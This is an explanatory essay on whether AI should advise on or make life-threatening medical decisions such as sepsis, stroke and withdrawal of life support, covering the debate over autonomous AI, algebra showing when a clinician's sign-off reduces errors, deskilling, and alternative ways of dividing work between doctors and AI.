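# AI in life-threatening medical decisions: when to permit it, and what skills clinicians must keep

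## Which decisions are at stake and what AI does in them

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that draws conclusions from patient data, such as a scan, a set of blood results, a heart tracing or a doctor's notes. Much of its current work is clerical, such as drafting letters and summarising records. Some of it affects life-threatening decisions, meaning choices of diagnosis or treatment in which a wrong or late answer can kill or permanently disable the patient. Doctors, hospitals and regulators now have to settle whether AI should advise on those decisions or even make them. A single answer is unlikely to fit them all, because they differ more than the shared label suggests.

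### Four decisions

Sepsis is organ failure triggered by an infection. There are about 49 million cases and 13 million related deaths a year, according to the international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026). A doctor who suspects sepsis must usually decide whether to give antibiotics before the laboratory can confirm an infection. According to a summary by FreeCME, a medical education site, the campaign recommends giving them ideally within an hour if the patient is in septic shock (a dangerous fall in blood pressure) or is highly likely to have sepsis, and deciding within three hours if sepsis is only possible and there is no shock. The intensive-care physician Kathryn Pendleton told CHEST Physician that the 2026 guideline had "backed off a bit" from an absolute first-hour rule. An unnecessary dose does some harm, but the doctor can stop the drug the next morning, whereas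 a delay in treating a real infection cannot be undone. The patient's values hardly affect the decision, since few people who want to live would refuse an antibiotic.

In most acute strokes a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors can dissolve it with a drug or pull it out through a catheter. The window for the drug is 4.5 hours, or up to 9 hours in selected patients after advanced imaging, according to Patient Care Online's *Updated Stroke Guideline Signals Shift in Early Management and Treatment Eligibility* (2026). Doctors cannot remove the drug once it is in the blood, and it sometimes causes bleeding in the brain. Both treating and waiting can cause permanent disability. The patient's values matter more than in sepsis because some patients would risk death to avoid living with severe disability and others would not, but there is seldom time to discuss this.

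Most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain have nothing dangerous, but a few have a heart attack, a clot in the lung or a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that doctors at first miss 1.5% of heart attacks and 35.6% of aortic aneurysms and tears. Mistaking a torn aorta for a heart attack is dangerous because blood-thinning drugs that help in a heart attack can be fatal with a torn aorta. The decision stays fairly reversible while the patient is in the building, because staff can repeat the heart tracing and the blood tests, but once the patient goes home, they lose that chance.

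Withdrawing life support, for instance by turning off the ventilator of a patient who has not woken after a brain injury, is almost the opposite kind of decision. Doctors and family often have days to decide. The act is final, and once the patient has died, no one can find out whether the forecast of no recovery was mistaken. The right choice also depends on what the patient would have accepted, and two people with the same scan and the same odds may want opposite things.

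The emergency physician Imamu Tomlinson, interviewed in Tom's Guide's *AI could transform healthcare for the better*, would let AI inform a decision about withdrawal but never make it. He would apply the same rule to any life-altering treatment, which would include the stroke drug. His reasoning seems much stronger for withdrawal, which no amount of data can settle, than for stroke, where much of the decision depends on whether there is a clot.

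### How often doctors get it wrong

AI has to be judged against current practice, which often fails. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that each year in the United States, about 371,000 people die and 424,000 are permanently disabled after a missed or late diagnosis, a total of about 795,000.

The figure of 795,000 people seriously harmed by diagnostic error is an estimate. Researchers chose 15 dangerous diseases, five each from vascular disease, infection and cancer, and took the yearly number of new cases from hospital discharge records and cancer statistics. They multiplied the number of cases separately by two rates from earlier research, the share of cases that doctors miss and the share that end in serious harm because of the miss. For stroke, 952,000 cases and a miss rate of 17.5% give about 166,000 missed strokes. Applying the harm rate of 9.8% to the same 952,000 cases gives about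 94,000 people dead or disabled. Adding the other diseases in the same three groups brought the total to 603,000. Clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of all serious diagnostic harm to those groups, so the researchers divided 603,000 by 0.758 to get 795,000.

The estimate of 795,000 has a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a stricter way of counting hospital diagnoses lowers it to 549,000. Some of the inputs are very uncertain (the miss rate for sepsis is 9.9%, with a confidence interval from 2.8% to 20.6%), and the case numbers date from 2012 to 2014. More important for the argument about AI, a perfect diagnostician would save fewer than 795,000 people, because some would have died anyway. Newman-Toker and colleagues call the preventable share uncertain. They also left out people treated for diseases they do not have, and they do not consider diagnosis better if doctors miss fewer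 cases only by raising more false alarms.

Even so, doctors miss about 11% of cases across the three disease groups, whereas the experts the team cites would tolerate less than 1% for a dangerous disease. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a smaller and more direct retrospective study of 347 hospital patients, found that 52 (15%) had suffered a diagnostic error, with major harm in five.

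### What the software does, and how to measure it

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews systems in each of the roles that software can take. Alert systems, such as the Epic Sepsis Model that hundreds of US hospitals have run, warn that something may be wrong and leave the rest to the clinician. Advisory systems propose a diagnosis or treatment. For example, a doctor can type a case into a large language model (LLM), an AI trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. Triage systems sort patients by urgency, which changes who gets attention first. Some stroke centres use software that looks for a blocked large artery on a scan and messages the treatment team. Autonomous systems produce output that takes effect without a clinician approving that case. Sánchez's example is a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease with no specialist reading the images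 afterwards.

Alerts and advice are decision support, which leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals can also require human sign-off, meaning that a clinician must approve each output before it takes effect. A clinician who rejects an output, rightly or wrongly, overrides it. But support software can in effect act autonomously. When it moves some scans to the top of a list, it moves others to the bottom, and nobody may review that choice while those patients wait. Sánchez suggests that a missing alert may matter as much as a wrong one, because clinicians can take it as reassurance.

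Three numbers measure such a system's accuracy. Suppose an alert system monitors 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis. It fires for 80 of the patients with sepsis and for 90 of the 900 without it.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of sick patients the alert catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly leaves alone: 810 of 900, or 90%.
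- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alarms that are right: 80 of 170, or 47%.

The last number depends heavily on how common the disease is. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same software catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms are right. A nurse on that ward will soon learn to ignore them. Some real systems are less accurate than the one in this example. Sánchez cites an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model that found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

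A hospital can usually reduce missed cases by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about harm, not a technical one. Many false alarms may be tolerable if each leads to a blood test, but fewer are tolerable if each leads to a dose of a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain.

### The defibrillator as precedent

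For decades, automated external defibrillators (AEDs), the portable devices on the walls of airports and schools, have decided whether to shock someone whose heart has stopped. A bystander sticks two pads to the chest, and the software reads the heart's electrical rhythm. If it detects ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood, or certain very fast rhythms, it calls for a shock. *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, a page by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes two designs. Semi-automated devices prompt the user to press a button, and fully automated ones deliver the shock on their own. A bystander with minimal training cannot read a heart rhythm and so cannot check the software's decision. Pressing the button confirms little more than that nobody is touching the patient.

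*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) examined 285 cardiac arrests treated by the Paris fire brigade. Three emergency physicians labelled the recordings. The software advised a shock in 657 of 692 recordings of ventricular fibrillation, a sensitivity of 94.9%, compared with the American Heart Association's goal of more than 90%. It wrongly advised one in 10 of 1,720 recordings of rhythms that should not get a shock. Some of the team work for the manufacturer. The sensitivity is also somewhat overstated, because the study included only patients for whom the device had advised a shock at its first reading, which excluded any rhythm it missed at the very start.

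Automated external defibrillators (AEDs) do make mistakes, and some lead to wrongful shocks. Calle, De Leeuw and colleagues describe such shocks in *A fatal combination of situs inversus, pregnancy and cardiac arrest...* (2016). The software probably mistook a fast rhythm with unusually small waves for fibrillation. In *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (2018), Hulleman, Blom and colleagues report a 47-year-old man whose device mistook a disturbance in the heart's upper chambers for one in the lower chambers and shocked him.

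Society accepts these errors in large part because the machine has so little to decide. A person has already made the broad judgement that the patient is in cardiac arrest. Under the American Heart Association's *Part 7* (2025), its guideline on basic life support, a lay rescuer should assume cardiac arrest in an adult who is unresponsive and is not breathing or only gasping. Rescuers make errors too, often mistaking gasping for breathing. The software only has to give a yes-or-no answer about one electrical signal, and experts can check that answer afterwards against the recording.

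There is also no time to find a doctor. *Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that survival from witnessed ventricular fibrillation drops by 10–12% for every minute without a shock, or 3–4% if someone is giving chest compressions. A patient in ventricular fibrillation will almost certainly die if nobody acts, so an unnecessary shock does much less harm than failing to give a needed one. The patient's wishes rarely complicate the decision unless they have refused resuscitation in advance, which the software cannot detect.

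Few other decisions are this narrow. Spotting a blocked artery on a brain scan comes fairly close, but deciding whether to treat it does not. Sepsis has no single signal that settles the diagnosis. Withdrawing life support differs from a narrow decision in nearly every way, because there is time to think, nobody can check the answer afterwards, and the decision depends mostly on the patient's wishes.

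In hospitals, doctors can also stay involved by deciding in advance the circumstances in which a defibrillator will act. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* explains that physicians can program a fully automatic version individually for patients on a monitor.

### Who does the permitting

AI can be "permitted" in a decision in four senses, and people arguing about it often switch between them. A regulator permits a product to be sold for a stated purpose. Before a defibrillator can be sold, for example, the FDA requires evidence that gives reasonable assurance it is safe and effective. The profession permits a practice by writing it into guidelines and treating it as what a competent colleague would do. A hospital permits a system by buying it, connecting it to patient records and deciding who receives its alerts. A clinician permits it case by case, by choosing whether to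 act on its output.

An AI tool can have permission at one level and not at another. Sánchez notes that the Epic Sepsis Model was deployed before any outside evaluation, so hospitals had permitted it long before the profession had independent evidence to weigh. A doctor who consults a public chatbot about a patient may have no permission except their own. Even when a regulator has approved a tool, the doctor must still decide whether to trust a particular alert. What the law currently requires at each level is a separate matter.

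Doctors' use of AI is growing quickly, but few use it to help with diagnosis. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), puts the share using AI in their practices at 81%. The full results, in the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, show that 72% named at least one use, while the other 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. These figures are self-reported, and the survey did not ask how many of the diagnoses were of dangerous conditions. Physicians also wanted a part in their practice's decision to permit an AI tool, with 55% wanting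 to be consulted before adoption and a further 30% wanting responsibility for it.

### What clinicians must still be able to do

Any rule that keeps a human in charge assumes that the human is competent, and competence here covers three separate abilities. One is unaided performance, which in a hospital with an AI sepsis alert means how well a doctor recognises sepsis from the patient, the chart and the blood results when the AI is switched off.

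Judging an AI output is a different skill. The doctor has to tell a good alert from a bad one, which takes medical knowledge and some sense of where the software tends to fail. This skill is limited because, as Sánchez points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot tell from them how reliable the system is across a whole hospital.

Taking over when the AI fails requires further skills. Clinicians have to notice that the system has stopped or gone wrong, work out which patients it has left unmonitored, and do its work at the speed the ward is used to, possibly with fewer staff because the hospital cut jobs when it had the software. A doctor can have one of these abilities without the others. An experienced physician new to the system may diagnose very well but not know when to distrust it, while a junior doctor who trained with it may know all its quirks but be unable to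 manage without it.

AI can weaken these abilities in three ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against better evidence, and it undermines the judging of outputs. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician once had, because AI now does the task. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire the skill, because AI did the task throughout training. Both weaken clinicians' ability to perform the task unaided, and therefore to take over from AI. In the AMA survey, 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned that students and trainees would lose skills to AI, while 28% had that concern about their own skills.

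## The arguments for and against, and when a human check adds safety

Regulators mostly assume that a doctor's check makes AI safer. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (Toro-Tobon, *Clinician in the loop*, 2026). In August 2026, four authors argued in JAMA that such checks will soon do more harm than good in much of medicine.

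### The case for letting AI decide alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who once advised the White House on health policy, is the lead author of the opinion piece *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. His co-authors are the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the four hold that LLMs already surpass doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment, and managing certain chronic diseases such as diabetes. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work, and maybe a lot of it, by 2030.

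The authors think it would be a mistake for doctors to check AI's answers wherever AI is consistently better than they are. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people alone did better than the AI, pairing the two improved the results. When the AI alone did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion. The physician Rajiva Gupta, writing in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, adds that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it, though fewer than half of the teams beat both partners working separately. A doctor working with AI can therefore do better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone, so whether the pairing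 is an improvement depends on which of the two a hospital would otherwise have used.

In one study of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while doctors using it had a median of 76%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The essay offers two explanations for the gap, which are deskilling and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among experts. The essay also cites chess, where teams of humans and computers once beat computers alone but had stopped doing so by 2017. Chess is a weak comparison because both players can see every piece, while doctors often have to gather missing information about the patient.

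The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated patients and that some studies still find doctors equal or better. They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Stronger models have since replaced most of those in the studies, so the scores probably understate how well AI would now do on the same tests. But higher scores would not show how well AI does with real patients.

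Two of the four authors stand to profit if they are right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a company that provides primary care online with AI. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and was an early backer of OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health-care holdings, and criticizes JAMA's press release for calling the piece a peer-reviewed study. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, and would like each to appear with a rebuttal by someone who does not. This conflict of interest is a good reason to examine closely which studies the authors chose. They dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection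 is reasonable, but it also applies to some of their own evidence.

### The replies

The medical associations reject the conclusion. The AMA and the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, want AI kept in a "supportive role", according to the research firm Advisory Board (2026). John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. He also wrote that medicine is not a collection of tasks, though Emanuel may be right about the tasks themselves.

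That week the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework with five lasting responsibilities for physicians. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* lists them as keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgement, shaping new models of care, ensuring that technology is used safely and fairly, and preparing the next generation. The framework expressly does not aim to preserve every task that doctors perform today, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Whyte's question about chest pain may not help his side either. A patient with a torn aorta needs the tear to be recognised, and if AI had been shown to miss fewer such tears, many people might choose the AI.

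Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, is closer to the essay's position. In *A Giant Leap* (2026), he argues that AI need not be perfect, only better. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, the book describes a two-tier future in which doctors and algorithms together provide the best care, but most patients get the machine alone. Wachter agrees that doctors sometimes get in AI's way, but he warns of a "doorman fallacy". People expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but expensive buildings still employ them because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Doctors likewise do other work, such as breaking bad news and helping people choose.

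Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that keeping a doorman causes no deaths. They compare a doctor who supervises AI to a human driver with automatic safety features. By their figures, such a driver would cause 70% more deaths than Waymo's driverless cars. Their reply works well for sepsis, where speed and accuracy are nearly all that matters, but badly for withdrawing life support, where much of the doctor's job is the kind of work Wachter's doorman comparison describes.

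Much of their disagreement is about who gathers the facts. Wachter expects AI to beat doctors often when someone gives it a curated set of facts, but patients seldom know which of their symptoms matter. He cites an Oxford study in which members of the public consulted AI about written scenarios. Dubois reports in *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here’s What I Found* that the roughly 1,300 participants got the right advice on how urgently to seek care only about 43% of the time. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were relaying someone else's symptoms and understated them, so that the worst headache of a patient's life became a bad headache. They prefer a study of 461 real visits in which AI interviewed patients by online chat. The AI's treatment recommendations were better than the physicians', even though the physicians could see the AI's.

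A critique appended to Prasad's post sides with Wachter and goes further, arguing that in every study where a model beats doctors, a human expert had already assembled and checked the case. When Hager's team made models gather the information themselves from the records of 2,400 real patients, they performed much worse. In the 461 visits the AI did collect the facts, which partly answers the critique. But patients with a dangerous illness may be confused or unconscious, and no patient can type in certain facts, such as a difference in blood pressure between the two arms, which can be a sign of a torn aorta.

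The cardiologist Eric Topol, of Scripps Research, said that the essay's claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, praises large randomised trials in which AI helped doctors find more cancers and polyps, but considers LLMs unready for broad medical use. Those trials compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not, so they did not test whether AI alone would have done better. Topol also told Hiltzik (2026), in *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet*, that health care cannot tolerate significant errors. But it already does, as Topol acknowledges in his own essay by citing Newman-Toker and colleagues' estimate. Emanuel agrees that trials with real patients are needed, and blames their absence on missing rules for approval, liability and payment.

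In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji questions whether studies are measuring the right things. For decades hospitals tried to improve care by scoring processes, such as whether doctors followed a guideline, and learned that a better score does not always mean a healthier patient. Ranji writes that the studies behind the essay he discusses mostly score processes too. He mentions a Kenyan trial in which AI improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure. How much this matters depends on the decision. Recognising a heart attack sooner is closely tied to survival because effective treatment exists, but a more complete list of possible diagnoses for a vague complaint may not change the patient's outcome.

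### The moral arguments

The simplest moral argument for AI is that it could save lives. If AI prevented one in a hundred of the American deaths that Newman-Toker and colleagues link to missed or late diagnosis, about 3,700 people a year would live. But this argument needs a fair comparison of AI's and doctors' error rates, and Emanuel admits in Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) that nobody knows exactly how often doctors fail to diagnose patients properly. AI and doctors also make different mistakes, so a switch that saves ten patients may kill one whom a doctor would have saved. Doctors accept such trades whenever they adopt a new drug with a rare fatal side effect. Emanuel expects the public to forgive a death caused by a machine less readily than one caused by a person. That matters in practice if people stop trusting hospitals, but both deaths are equally bad for the patient.

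A second argument is about accountability. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* follows the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino in holding that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. AI does none of these things, so the paper concludes that clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to it. *Beyond the Exam* proposes "redlines", decisions that must stay under human authority however well AI performs, because exams can show that a system is capable but not that anyone can hold it to account.

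If an AI is not a moral agent, some person or institution must answer for its mistakes, but this doesn't mean a doctor must approve each case. Hospitals already answer for laboratory machines, though no doctor re-checks every result. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* considers spreading liability among the physician, the hospital that deployed the tool and the developer. Toro-Tobon objects that requiring a doctor's sign-off puts nearly all the liability on the doctor. In his example, an endocrinologist sees a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Following the AI may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and being liable if the AI was right. The extra work and legal risk give the doctor a reason to agree with the AI regardless of the medical evidence.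 Emergency staff interviewed for *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department* foresaw the same problem for doctors who do not act on an AI's suggestion.

Using AI also raises the problem of consent, because patients have a right to decide what happens to them, and that arguably includes a say in whether a machine decides. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* reports that patients often want a physician's oversight before they will trust AI. But Topol describes people already using chatbots for diagnoses and second opinions, and cites a review of 15 studies, all but two of which found that patients perceived more empathy in chatbots' written replies than in clinicians'. This evidence doesn't show whether someone would accept an AI's decision to give the stroke drug. There is seldom time to ask, so a hospital would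 have to find out beforehand what its patients are willing to accept.

Consent also means less when patients have no alternative. Gupta warns that India must not give AI-only care to people who cannot afford a doctor, and Wachter's two tiers of care raise the same concern for richer countries. If AI alone were more accurate, patients in the cheaper tier might get better diagnoses, but they would still have had no choice.

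AI can also help a patient consent. The physician and writer John Lantos, who had a dangerous heart rhythm, asked ChatGPT to describe his prospects first optimistically and then pessimistically. He found it more helpful than his doctors because he could explore his situation at his own pace. He is one unusually well-informed patient, but his case shows the difference between explaining a decision and making it, which people tend to confuse.

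*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors have a duty to explain their decisions. Doctors owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy, and to give it they must be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. If a "black box" AI (one whose workings people cannot follow) makes the choice, neither the doctor nor the AI can explain it, so doctors should not simply rely on such an AI.

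The argument is weakest where it claims that respect always requires an explanation of how the decision was reached. Doctors use trial results to justify prescribing some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. A doctor could similarly say of an AI, "It finds more blocked arteries than we do, and here is the one it found on your scan." That is probably enough for most patients, but not when the patient has to weigh one outcome against another, because then they need to know what the recommendation assumes about what they want. LLMs, unlike older image classifiers, can produce reasons on request, but a plausible reason may not be what produced the answer, which is sometimes true of doctors' reasons too.

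Better forecasts cannot settle decisions that depend on values, such as whether to withdraw life support. *Medical Science Shouldn't Platform Automating End-of-Life Care*, an attack on an article about using AI in such decisions, objects to the idea that a machine with enough data will give the correct and unbiased answer. But the passage it quotes from that article makes a more modest proposal, that AI should help relatives and clinicians, not replace them. An AI could conceivably predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and relatives sometimes guess wrong. But the prediction would only be evidence, and a family may reasonably want a person to weigh it and answer for the result.

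Allocating organs also involves values, but much of it is already calculation. In the United States, a formula ranks people waiting for a liver, largely by how likely they are to die soon without one. People decided publicly and in advance how much urgency should count, and a computer applies their rule to each patient. An AI that predicted more accurately who will die soonest would fit into this system quite easily, but one that learned from past decisions whom to favour would not, because nobody would have chosen the values it applied.

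The last moral argument is that if a tool is better, refusing to use it harms patients, so those who refuse bear the burden of proof. Emanuel wrote in The Atlantic that excessive caution could hold "untold numbers of Americans back from better health", a line that an internist attacks in The Blaze's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026). The ethical principle behind Emanuel's point is sound. *Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support* puts it in terms that most doctors would accept: a physician's freedom to decide exists for the sake of the patient's health, not so that the physician can treat as they please. Doctors should use AI where it improves decisions, and nobody should require them to perform a review that is beyond their abilities.

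The internist replies that none of the essay's studies is a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial with hard clinical outcomes. That standard is too strict, because there is no placebo for a diagnosis. The essay does cite a randomised trial, in which people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days with standard care. Withholding the tool for that task already needs a justification. The case for a duty to let AI decide alone is much weaker for sepsis or stroke, because so little of the essay's evidence concerns emergencies.

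### When sign-off reduces errors

The so-called fundamental theorem of health informatics holds that a person and a computer together do better than either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that studies in which AI alone beats doctors using the same AI contradict this theorem. Simple algebra shows when the theorem fails.

Suppose an AI makes a recommendation and a doctor must approve or reject it. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor catches and puts right, and *o* the share of correct outputs that the doctor wrongly overrides. Without the doctor, the error rate is *e*. With the doctor, the errors are the AI mistakes that slip through, *e*(1 − *c*), plus the new mistakes that the doctor introduces, (1 − *e*)*o*. The total is lower than *e* only if

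*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *o*

A doctor's check adds safety only if the doctor corrects more errors than they create. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, an AI that is wrong 5% of the time makes 50 errors. A doctor who catches 60% of them removes 30 and leaves 20. If the same doctor wrongly overrides 4% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 38 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58. If the doctor wrongly overrides only 1%, that adds 9.5, and the total falls to about 30.

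| Illustration, per 1,000 decisions | *e* | *c* | *o* | Errors, AI alone | Errors with sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor overrides too readily | 5% | 60% | 4% | 50 | 58 |
| Doctor overrides sparingly | 5% | 60% | 1% | 50 | 29.5 |
| Better AI, same sparing doctor | 1% | 60% | 1% | 10 | 13.9 |
| Doctor has lost some skill | 5% | 30% | 1% | 50 | 44.5 |
| Doctor has lost most of it | 5% | 15% | 1% | 50 | 52 |

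The third row illustrates the essay's argument. The doctor is as good as in the row above, but the AI makes 10 errors instead of 50, so the doctor has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly override. Rearranging the condition gives *c*/*o* > (1 − *e*)/*e*, which means the doctor must be far more likely to override a wrong output than a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 if the AI errs 5% of the time, and 99 if it errs 1% of the time. At 0.1%, the error rate Emanuel used as an example in his interview with Southwick, the ratio must exceed 999, and it is hard to believe that any doctor could manage that across ordinary cases.

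Equivalently, sign-off helps only if doctors override more wrong outputs than right ones, so more than half of all overrides must be correct. A hospital can estimate this share without knowing the AI's overall error rate, by recording overrides and tracking what happened to the patients. An override should count as correct only if the doctor's alternative was right, because replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't help the patient.

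The algebra treats the doctor's habits as fixed, and critics of the essay could fairly object that a doctor who learns that an AI is right 99% of the time will presumably override it less. But *c* and *o* tend to fall together, because a doctor who stops questioning the AI makes no wrong overrides and also catches no errors. Bihorac's *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026) describes experiments in which wrong AI suggestions lowered the scores even of doctors trained to evaluate them. Outside medicine, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks from six domains. With the forms of AI assistance tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. A hospital that measured only its doctors' accuracy in such a case would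 see an improvement and miss that they had become worse at checking the AI.

Deskilling lowers *c*, the share of AI errors the doctor catches. If the AI errs in 5% of cases and the doctor wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs, sign-off stops helping once the doctor catches fewer than 19% of the errors. It may stop helping sooner, since a less skilled doctor may also reject more correct outputs. If *c* drops to 30% and *o* rises to 2%, sign-off results in 54 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with 50 for the AI alone.

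Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. The doctor who raised the total from 50 to 58 removed 30 errors and added 38. If the 30 were missed infections, each with a 20% risk of death, and the 38 each carried a 5% risk, the doctor would prevent six deaths and cause about two. The check would then be worth having even though it increased the number of errors. But if the 38 were correct sepsis warnings that the doctor dismissed, with a 20% risk each, and the 30 were false alarms with a 5% risk each, the doctor would cause seven or eight deaths and prevent one or two. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors the doctor removes and adds, and it cannot learn that from the AI's accuracy or the doctor's.

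The value of a doctor's check also depends on what the doctor knows that the AI does not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a person working with an AI can outperform either alone, but only when the AI is strong enough to help and not strong enough to replace the person. That range narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. In a test on written cases, the doctor and the AI read the same text, so the overlap is about as large as it can be and the doctor has little to add. At a bedside, the doctor can also see the patient, so results from written cases may underrate the value of sign-off in real emergencies, though by how much is unknown. That advantage shrinks if the doctor is approving outputs from a screen in another building.

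Doctors' ability to work without AI matters during outages, even for tasks where their sign-off adds no value. Suppose the AI is unavailable for 1% of decisions, or 10 in 1,000, and reliance on it has raised doctors' unaided error rate from 15% to 25%. They would make 2.5 errors in those ten decisions instead of 1.5, or one extra error per 1,000 decisions overall. That is small beside the 100 or so errors that the AI prevents if it errs 5% of the time and doctors used to err 15% of the time. But the extra errors all fall on patients treated during outages, which are concentrated in time. If a hospital network that makes 1,000 such decisions a day lost its AI for 1% of a year, or 3.65 days, its doctors would make about 365 extra errors in that time. Emanuel himself says that hospitals will need doctors who can manage without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks.

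### Other ways to divide the work

Instead of approving every output, doctors could decide only the cases in which the AI's confidence is low and leave the rest to the AI. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, with 16 in the 800 where its confidence is high and 34 in the other 200. If doctors take over those 200 and get 10% wrong, they make 20 errors and the total falls to 36. If those cases are hard for doctors too and they get 25% wrong, they make 50 errors and the total rises to 66. The benefit depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors, and on whether doctors do better than the AI in the cases they take over.

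Neither condition held in the tests reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The AI's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong. The AI erred where people did not on only 8.9% of the items, and combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. On the items where the AI was unsure, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions rather than because they caught mistakes.

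Narrow medical tasks may suit this method better. ChestLink, a European-certified system, reports some chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist and leaves the rest to radiologists. According to *Beyond autonomy* (2026), it has a sensitivity of 99.9% and handles 36.4% of normal X-rays on its own. It only has to recognise normal films, not diagnose disease, and its designers can set the threshold so that any doubtful film goes to a radiologist.

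Another option is for the doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and to order a further test or consult a second doctor if the two differ. This keeps the AI from influencing the doctor's initial judgement and keeps the doctor's diagnostic skill in use. It takes longer, and it works only if the follow-up to a disagreement is useful. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes radiologists working with CheXpert, an image-reading system that could not discuss its findings, so when they disagreed with it they could only accept or reject its assessment. Two clinicians who disagreed might have found out what one of them had overlooked, or arrived at a third diagnosis. LLMs can take part in such a discussion, but a fluent argument for a wrong answer could be harder to overrule than a score alone.

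Doctors can also make their decisions in advance. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, gives insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the target and the limits, and the system instructs the patient directly within them. It can also withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. This arrangement resembles the hospital defibrillator that a physician programs for a particular patient. It suits decisions that recur often and have a measurable goal, but it would help little with a patient who arrives with unexplained chest pain.

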